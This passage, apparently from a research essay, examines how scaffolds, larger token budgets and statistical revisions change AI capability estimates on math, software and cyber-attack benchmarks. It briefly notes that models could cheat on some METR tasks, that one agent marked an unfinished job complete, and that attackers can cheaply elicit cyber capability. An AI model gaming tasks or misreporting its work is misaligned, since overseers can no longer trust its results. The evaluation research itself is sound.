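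### Mathematics, science and puzzles

Re-tests of newer models suggest that the Naptime result reflects more than one badly designed test. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had three models check and revise their own proofs. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor (2025) reports a new scaffold for a test in which models reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of game-like puzzles and compares one model's scores with and without a hand-built scaffold.

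| Model and test | First score | Later score | What changed | How long the first score stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems | Rounds of checking and revision | Under a month |
| Grok-4, same contest | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems | Same | Under three months |
| GPT-5, same contest | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems | Same | Under three months |
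| Gemini 2.5 Pro, university mathematics contest 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% | Same | Both scores appeared together |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78%, then 95% | Scaffold, then grading | About a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ARC-AGI-3 puzzle TR87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% | Hand-built scaffold | Both scores appeared together |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ARC-AGI-3 puzzle BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Same | Not overturned |

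The first Olympiad scores came from a fairly serious attempt at elicitation. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the most promising for human graders. Huang and Yang instead had the model draft a proof and improve it. The same model, under a second prompt, then acted as a strict examiner and listed the errors, after which it revised the proof and the cycle began again. They accepted a proof only when it passed five checks. The models had no web search, code or other tools. (Huang and Yang give the result as about 85.7 percent, though five problems out of six is 83.3 percent.)

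Part of the gain came from more computing. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Each further round gave it more tokens to use. But the 32 separate drafts in MathArena's test also took a lot of computing, so how the model used its tokens probably mattered as well as how many it had.

In their first experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Huang and Yang gave it hints on two of the problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other, so it had solved only three unaided. Later runs solved both without the hints, using more compute. MathArena's test on the university contest is even clearer evidence, because Huang and Yang had published their code before the contest took place. The same scaffold raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from one that would have ranked 92nd among the 434 human participants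 to one that would have ranked third.

The first CORE-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.5 also came from a scaffold built for the purpose, which Kapoor's team used for every model so that comparisons would be fair. Within days, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, the coding tool from its developer, Anthropic. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the Claude Code run scored 78 percent and cost $87, while the two runs with the first scaffold scored 42 percent and cost $153 and $169. Even a tester with a tight budget could therefore have used the better method.

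The rise from 78 to 95 percent came from corrections to the benchmark, not from better elicitation. The automatic grader had rejected answers that differed slightly in rounding or relied on reasonable readings of vague questions. Kapoor's team checked the disputed answers by hand, marked eight tasks correct and dropped a ninth because the data it needed was no longer online. Few of these errors had been noticed when the best systems scored around 20 percent. Kapoor suggests that faulty grading is often why a benchmark's last few tasks remain unsolved, so researchers should check those tasks by hand before treating them as evidence of inability.

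Claude Code raised the scores of two other models by smaller amounts, Sonnet 4 from 33 to 47 percent and Sonnet 4.5 from 44 to 62. Opus 4.1 fell from 51 to 42, a difference of four tasks out of 45 that may be chance. Kapoor's team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the older scaffold's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the instructions were the cause, a scaffold that worked well for one generation of models can work poorly for the next, and a tester who keeps it for consistency will understate what the new models can do.

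The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles come with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Their scores depend on how many moves they take compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, hired researchers to build scaffolds after seeing only three puzzles, then tried the scaffolds on the rest of the public set. With a scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one puzzle and zero on another. The model could therefore read the screen and make moves through the standard interface, but the scaffold's strategy didn't carry over to the second puzzle.

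The foundation leaves such scaffolds out of its official ranking because it wants to measure how a model copes unprepared. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent there, on a harder set of puzzles. That score was never meant to show the limit of what the model can do with help, though a reader could easily take it that way. A score achieved with a scaffold can also mislead. The foundation released another scaffold that scores 100 percent on every public puzzle, but it does so by replaying recorded human moves, so its score is not evidence of what any model can do.

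Most of these models run on their developers' computers, where outsiders can't inspect the weights. A developer could swap in a better model between two tests, and the re-test would then compare two different models. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) put the same 78 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day, with the same prompts, software and grading. The model got 58.4 percent right in the first ten days, 59.2 percent in the next ten and 57.1 percent in the last ten, differences well within the noise. This is a small check, since it covers one model over one month. Glazunov and Brand's own result is better protected, because they reran the original prompt and so measured the old and new methods in the same study.

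### A common unit for the gains

A rise from 42 to 78 percent on one test may be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 58 to 95 percent on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement.

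The gain from an enhancement, such as a better prompt or a tool, is how many times as much computing it would take to train a model of the same family that reaches the same score without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing, so the gain on those questions was more than 20.

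Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. A selection follows.

| Enhancement | Weights | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Unchanged | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Unchanged | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
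| A scaffold in which the model plans, acts and learns from mistakes | Unchanged | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Changed | Over 20 on three kinds of question | Same |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text, then taking the most common of many answers | Changed | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, over 6 on two science tests | Over 64 times for mathematics, over 16 for science |

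The first three rows concern strictly fixed models. The last row shows that a gain can be narrow, since the same combination produced a gain hundreds of times larger in mathematics than in science. A gain of 10 on a coding test therefore doesn't make a model as useful in general as one trained with ten times the compute.

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01 percent is $5,000. Far more people could therefore afford to improve such a model than to train one.

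These estimates are rough, and Davidson and colleagues don't put high confidence in any single figure. They ran no experiments and took each gain from published results, usually from the paper that introduced the technique, and inventors tend to test an idea where it works well. They also didn't know how far the gains add up when someone combines techniques, or how the gains change with model size.

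The figures may not carry over to current models either. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that outsiders first added step-by-step reasoning on top of GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Asking a model to reason step by step adds less when its developer has already trained it to do so. The trip-planning model Qwen3-14B even did worse with a step-by-step prompt and its thinking mode on. New techniques keep appearing, as Claude Code and Huang and Yang's scaffold show, but the gains from 2023 don't show how much the new techniques will add.

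### How often does this happen?

Competent testers have more than once missed most of what a model could do on a test. These cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because a retest that dramatically reverses the first result is much easier to publish than one that fails again.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose researchers re-test 100 findings that a model failed, and the score jumps in 10 of them. If they publish all 10 jumps and only 5 of the 90 re-tests in which the score changed little, two-thirds of the published re-tests will report a jump, although the true rate was 10 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, because the unpublished re-tests can't be counted.

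A few published retests found that a model still failed, mostly alongside a success. Opus 4.6 still scored zero on one ARC-AGI-3 puzzle in the same comparison that raised its score to 97.1 percent on another. All three of Huang and Yang's models failed the sixth Olympiad problem, a hard question about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on a false assumption about where a tile could lie, and the rounds of checking and revision didn't fix it. Huang and Yang take the shared failure as a sign that current models still have serious difficulty with some kinds of combinatorial reasoning. This is also a claim that models lack a capability, and it is based on one problem and one scaffold.

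Researchers also choose which tests to repeat. Glazunov and Brand picked CyberSecEval 2 partly because they could see flaws in how it posed its tasks. Researchers have less reason to repeat a test that already lets the model use tools, reason and make many attempts, and repeating it would probably raise the score less. The largest jumps may therefore come from the weakest first tests. This explanation fits Naptime better than the Olympiad or CORE-Bench, where the first testers made a real effort and still recorded less than half, or little more than half, of the later score.

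Some of the bias runs the other way, because nobody re-tests most findings of failure, especially once a newer model is out, and people who get a model to do something dangerous have reasons to keep the method secret. Smaller gains also attract less attention than sudden ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on several other benchmarks have climbed steadily, by significant amounts, while the underlying model stayed the same. So a typical re-test might well find some gain, though perhaps nothing like a rise from 5 to 71 percent. The published cases aren't enough to determine the size of a typical gain, or a number of points that one could safely add to an old score.

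### Old findings on newer models

A better estimate would come from re-testing every finding on a list and reporting every result. Queen and Zou (2026) did this in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, but with newer models. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and ran each original set-up on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

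By that measure, 22 findings had expired and 17 had weakened, while 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings described mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters in a word, getting arithmetic wrong in unfamiliar number bases or missing facts in the middle of a long text. The findings that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. For instance, models that act as judges favour their own writing more strongly than before.

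Fewer than half the findings in Queen and Zou's study expired, and Gubailovsky's news report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026) puts their average life at about 16 months. The shortest-lived finding, that models reason for too long about simple arithmetic, lasted about six weeks. The same report says about 60 percent of the flaws were still noticeable in new models two years after publication. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, says it shows that most claims about language models don't hold up a few months after publication, which is too strong even for the models Queen and Zou tested.

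None of these figures is a decay rate for a fixed model, which would require retesting the same model with different methods. Queen and Zou instead gave the same prompts to different models. In their leading example, researchers in 2023 asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55 percent of the works it cited didn't exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a citation. To find out whether GPT-3.5 could have done better, someone would have to give it a better prompt or a catalogue to search and count the false citations again.

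Turner gives an example of confusing the two questions. A paper published in April 2026 reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question, but all the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A newer model that beats the students would refute only the general claim about generative AI.

The share of expired findings could be higher or lower than the rate for fixed models. An old model may lack an ability that its successors gained in training, and Queen and Zou would then count the finding as expired even though it remains true of the old model. A better scaffold might also bring out an ability in the old model that the original prompts don't bring out in any model, and their method would then count the finding as persisting.

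Many of the 50 findings aren't claims of inability. Some concern biases or flattery, and some are closer to demonstrations of capability. One finding that weakened is that models are susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Newer models resist jailbreaks better, but a jailbreak that worked on an old model still works on that model's weights.

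## How much does a test's spending limit hide?

Naptime and the Olympiad scaffold raised scores by changing how testers used a model. Testers can also keep the same method and let the model work longer. Nearly every test of an AI agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it act over many steps) limits the tokens, turns, time or money a run may use. A turn is one cycle in which the model acts and sees the result. Limits keep a test affordable, but most scoring rules give a run that hits the limit the same zero as a run that ends with a wrong answer. A reader who sees only the score can't tell the two apart and may conclude the model cannot do the task.

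*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports an extreme case from an experiment in which models repair faulty programs. A weaker model fixed 11.1 percent of the programs without a token cap and none under any of the caps. All 108 of its capped runs ended because they ran out of tokens. The paper describes this model as limited by its capability, and 11.1 percent is low, but a tester with only the capped runs would have reported that it could not fix any of the programs.

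### Running out or falling short

Testers can tell which failures a small budget caused by giving every run a large budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. Suppose ten runs at a task each have a budget of 10 million tokens, and three succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 8 million tokens. The success rate is then 10 percent at a budget of 1 million tokens, 20 percent at 5 million and 30 percent at 10 million. In general, if run *i* first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, the success rate at budget *t* is the share of runs for which κᵢ ≤ *t*. One test with a large budget therefore gives an estimate of the success rate at every smaller budget.

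Plotting these rates gives a curve of success against tokens, usually on a scale where each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, points out that the final score is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising at the cap. If the curve has reached a plateau, meaning it has been flat for a long stretch, using more tokens in the same way would probably add little, but the plateau alone does not show that the model lacks the capability.

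Testing an agent at even two time limits can show how much the shorter one hides. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to write training exercises for another model. An exercise was usable only if, among other conditions, the other model solved it in one to four of six attempts. With 45 minutes per exercise, no agent scored above 0.2 out of 1. To find out whether the agents only needed more time, Luo and colleagues reran the best one, Kimi K3, with 180 minutes. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541.

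Time mattered here because the only way to learn how hard an exercise is for a model is to run the model on it and then adjust the exercise. Each usable exercise cost about the same in the longer runs ($12.62) as in the short ones ($11.88). Luo and colleagues did not rerun the other four agents, so those agents' low scores could reflect either the time limit or the agents' limited ability.

Lifting a cap does not always help this much. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap artifacts that handle a large workload. Removing a cap of 5 million tokens improved some agents a lot, but most still fell short for other reasons. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent had stopped on its own. One agent opened an input file with millions of entries, ignored a warning that the tool had cut off the output, and concluded that there were only 49 entries. It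 answered those and marked the job complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A larger budget would not have prevented that mistake, but a better tool or an instruction to check the file size might have.

### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

AISI also ran the broadest study of spending limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of these on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two security benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results on up to ten models. They ran each model five separate times on every task in each version of the test, with caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

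A model can take in only so much text at once, and the lowest limit in the study was about 200,000 tokens. To let runs continue past that limit, the scaffold replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary that the model wrote, a technique called compaction. In the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try something different. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

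The table compares results at each benchmark's usual budget with those at the study's cap. The fourth column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget. The last column covers runs in which the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether its answers were right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and study's cap, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Failed runs that used up their tokens |
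|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 | 8% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 | 1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 | Under 1% |

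TerminalBench scores rose about as little as SWE-Bench Pro scores, but McFadyen and colleagues raised TerminalBench's token budget by only 37 percent. Relative to the size of the budget increase, TerminalBench scores rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores. Failed runs also used up their tokens most often on TerminalBench, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

The "usual" figure for TerminalBench is also the top of a range. Published tests allow between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 10 minutes corresponds to about 1 million tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks, so a tester who stopped at the low end of normal practice would have missed that gain.

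The study's two large gains, 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, are uncertain. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so its average gain is fewer than two extra problems solved. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training.

HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget over 600 times as large barely improved their scores. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no comparable way to check its answer. But McFadyen and colleagues list other possible reasons for the plateau, including a grader that can't detect further improvement and a scaffold that doesn't suit the task.

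On most benchmarks, failed runs usually ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens, so raising the token cap alone would not have changed those runs. The rule that stopped a run after three identical answers could have produced some of the flat curves, since the model might have found a better answer later.

Readers of published scores can rarely make these distinctions. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn limit.

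### What longer security tests found

One of the two security benchmarks is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. "Still improving" meant gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in the token budget, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. That is a low bar, because with 355 runs per model, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would meet it.

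Earlier work by AISI and Irregular, which runs its own security tests, shows that late successes can be more common than that. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is a little over 5 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so at that rate the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per run.

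These runs were inexpensive. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and paid from under $1 to about $20 for most tasks, though a few hard ones approached $100. At $10 a run, five runs at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. An attacker with only one target would pay much less, so if a claim that a model can't do these tasks relies on a cap of 2 million tokens, it is weak evidence about real attackers.

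Measuring the whole curve precisely takes more answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, consider a method that samples several answers and keeps the one that a checking program scores highest. For a test of 100 questions, they calculate that a standard design needs 192,000 answers to estimate the success rate at 64 budgets to within about 3 points, with 95 percent confidence. They show that better designs can avoid much of this sampling, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between questions. A rough curve is usually enough to see whether the score is still rising, but not to show that the score falls just short of a threshold.

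AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports even larger effects on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no plateau. Getting this gain required no technical skill from the person running the model, only money for more tokens. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network. On a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, even the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of 7 steps.

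McFadyen and colleagues later looked at five models on the corporate network and found that two had levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low level, while Mythos Preview, the newest model and the first to complete both ranges, did so at a high one. A curve can therefore go flat because the model is stuck or because it has little left to gain.

Extra spending improves results less on some other security tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with spending, but by very different amounts for different models. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 added only 0.9 points, with an uncertainty range of −4.9 to +6.9. On BOTS v1, a set of defensive exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some of its rivals. Agents with higher spending often used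 the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key clue.

### Why the curves never fall

In the main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best answer. A run that succeeds counts as a success at every larger budget, even if the model later abandons the right answer, so their curves can never fall. When they instead scored runs without feedback by the first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro showed no drop.

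A longer budget can lower an agent's score when each budget is tested in separate runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimate redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. When agents had no extra information about the task, a longer budget lowered their mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, perhaps because they pursued a wrong approach further. When they had a description of the interface, the longer budget raised their mean score from −0.61 to −0.38.

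Scoring a model by its best answer makes sense if the user can tell which answer is best. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. A patient who receives five pieces of medical advice usually can't tell which is best, so a test that scores the last answer is more useful to them. For the patient, the rising curve overstates what the model can deliver.

The test may also give the model help that users don't have. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than one answer added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, 16.0 points compared with 12.7, and on the other three benchmarks it was too small to be sure of.

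Someone with an open scientific question has no answer key, so the smaller gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Feedback is more realistic in programming and security, where the software often shows whether an attempt worked. All the security runs included feedback, so they don't show how the models would do without it.

The curves also depend on how a model uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same number of tokens in total, and counted the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On HealthBench, where they counted a score above 0.38 as a success, the success rate rose from 50 percent with the long run to 78 percent with the shorter runs. It rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and by 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. HealthBench scores had levelled off for long runs,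 but starting again still produced better answers. Using more tokens in any of these ways does not substitute for a better scaffold, as the Naptime results showed.

### Older models level off sooner

Low spending limits were once more reasonable than they are now. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results on security tasks until about November 2025, because many models soon lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. When AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models the same large budgets, the older ones gained less. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study, Opus 4 and GPT-5, also levelled off earlier than most of the later ones.

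A failure by one of these older models is therefore stronger evidence of inability in one respect, because letting the model run for longer in the same scaffold would probably not have changed the result. A better scaffold still might, since Naptime's large gains came with even older models.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, but they found little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks they compared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend over time in the gain per token, although newer models keep improving up to larger budgets.

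A fixed cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's security tasks and a large set of software tasks, agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer. AISI estimates that the corporate network attack would take an expert 14 to 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A spending limit can greatly distort claims about the length of task a model can handle. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. A tester using the lower limit might have reported that the model could not reliably do security work that takes an expert two hours, even though it could with 50 million tokens.

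### When a plateau goes out of date

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2 million tokens per run on its software tasks. It thought this was enough not to hold agents back, because their performance seemed to level off early. By spring 2025 it was giving OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini 16 million. One of its researchers then commented that the 2 million limit was possibly outdated, but still mostly expected that more tokens would not help much. The limit may well have been high enough for the agents METR had observed when it set it, but that became doubtful when METR applied the same limit to newer ones.

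A model's performance can also plateau at a different point without any change to the model itself. If it stops improving because its conversation has outgrown the amount of text it can take in, compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation, may let it continue. AISI and Irregular used techniques of this kind in their long runs, and AISI says it can't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

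Comparisons with people show how quickly a general claim about plateaus can become outdated. In *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025), AI agents scored four times as high as human experts on research engineering tasks when both had two hours. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. Many people concluded from such results that agents soon stop benefiting from extra time. In July 2026, METR (2026) still described agents as better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones, but expected this to stop being true at some point.

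One benchmark from October 2026 already shows a different pattern. FrontierML, from the company Induction Labs, gives an agent 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 to build the best machine learning model it can for each of 21 tasks. The money pays for computing and data, so this budget covers much more than the agent's own tokens. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, report these scores:

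| Who did the work | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | not reported | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | not reported | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about 3 points per doubling of the budget, both from $10 to $50 and from $50 to $200, so its score shows no sign of levelling off. It gained 13.4 points in total, compared with the human's 10.1, although it started lower and so had more room to improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only 4.1 points. A $10 limit would therefore have hidden far more of Opus 5.5's capability than of Kimi K3.1 Pro's, at least within this range.

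Progress may resume even after a long flat stretch. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tracked AI research agents' best scores over the course of their runs and found long flat stretches between sudden improvements. Given the first 5 to 20 percent of a single run, no forecasting method did better than assuming the score would stay where it was. Strong language models did better when they saw the start of every run on a task. Their rankings of tasks by how much improvement was still to come had a correlation of about 0.7 with the actual results. Several runs that all go flat at the same level are therefore much better evidence of a plateau than one stalled run.

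## When do demonstrations of capability turn out wrong or lapse?

If a fixed model has written a working exploit, no later test can change that fact. But most published capability figures are estimates that combine many successes and failures, and they can fall as well as rise when the test or the statistical analysis changes. Some reported successes also turn out not to be genuine.

### How METR's estimates moved

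METR summarises what a model can do as a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. (AISI's horizon uses 80%.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is how long it takes a human expert, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model can work. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempt at a task, it estimates how long the task would take.

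The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at two hours and β at 1, the model should pass 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The curve averages over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

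A horizon is therefore not a lower bound like *L*ₙ, the best score so far. It depends on the failures as well as the successes, on the human times, and on which tasks METR happened to include. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates, in minutes, for models it had already measured:

| Model | Change | Old estimate (confidence interval) | New estimate (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
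| GPT-4, version 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4, version 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR attributes the changes mainly to revised tasks and random variation between runs. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR also switched to new testing software, but that mattered less. On the new set, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

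Most of the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, although GPT-4's 3.6 minutes is just below its old range. The new estimates don't mean that GPT-4 lost an ability or that GPT-5 gained one. If GPT-4 genuinely solved an eight-minute task in 2023, it can still solve that task, but the claim that it solves half of all such tasks has lapsed.

The 57 percent fall may also sound worse than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. In that range, a small change in how many tasks a model passes can change its horizon a lot.

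### The same runs, a different number

In March 2026, METR lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent when it corrected a statistical mistake. METR explains in a note on the change that its fitting method had penalized steep curves. This made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50 percent point lies near the longest tasks in the set, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length. The mistake therefore exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models and had less effect on older ones.

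Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest estimated horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and that estimate was the most sensitive to choices of this kind. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks are that long, and the human times for many of the long ones were estimated rather than measured.

About 15 percent of the tasks have public descriptions and solutions. Leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can move the result, and doubts that it is a sign the model had seen the answers. The tasks that mattered most were a handful of research engineering tasks about optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Simple checks found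 no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

Failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had actually failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The same alteration nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

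Other reasonable adjustments could raise or lower the estimates. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that allowing for errors in the human times could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The trend across models is much more robust than the figure for any one model, since the rate at which horizons double from one generation to the next changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

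A horizon is also a poor guide to work unlike the tasks used to measure it. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 came closer than those of a year earlier. A model's success on tasks that a computer can mark is solid evidence that it can do similar tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a research direction.

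### Why the best score on record creeps up

METR's estimates can fall partly because they use all the runs. A record of best scores keeps only the highest, so a lucky measurement can raise it but an unlucky one can't lower it. Suppose a model's true score on a test is 50 percent, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. A single measurement will average about 50, the best of two 51.7, the best of ten 54.6 and the best of a hundred 57.5, without any improvement in the model or the method.

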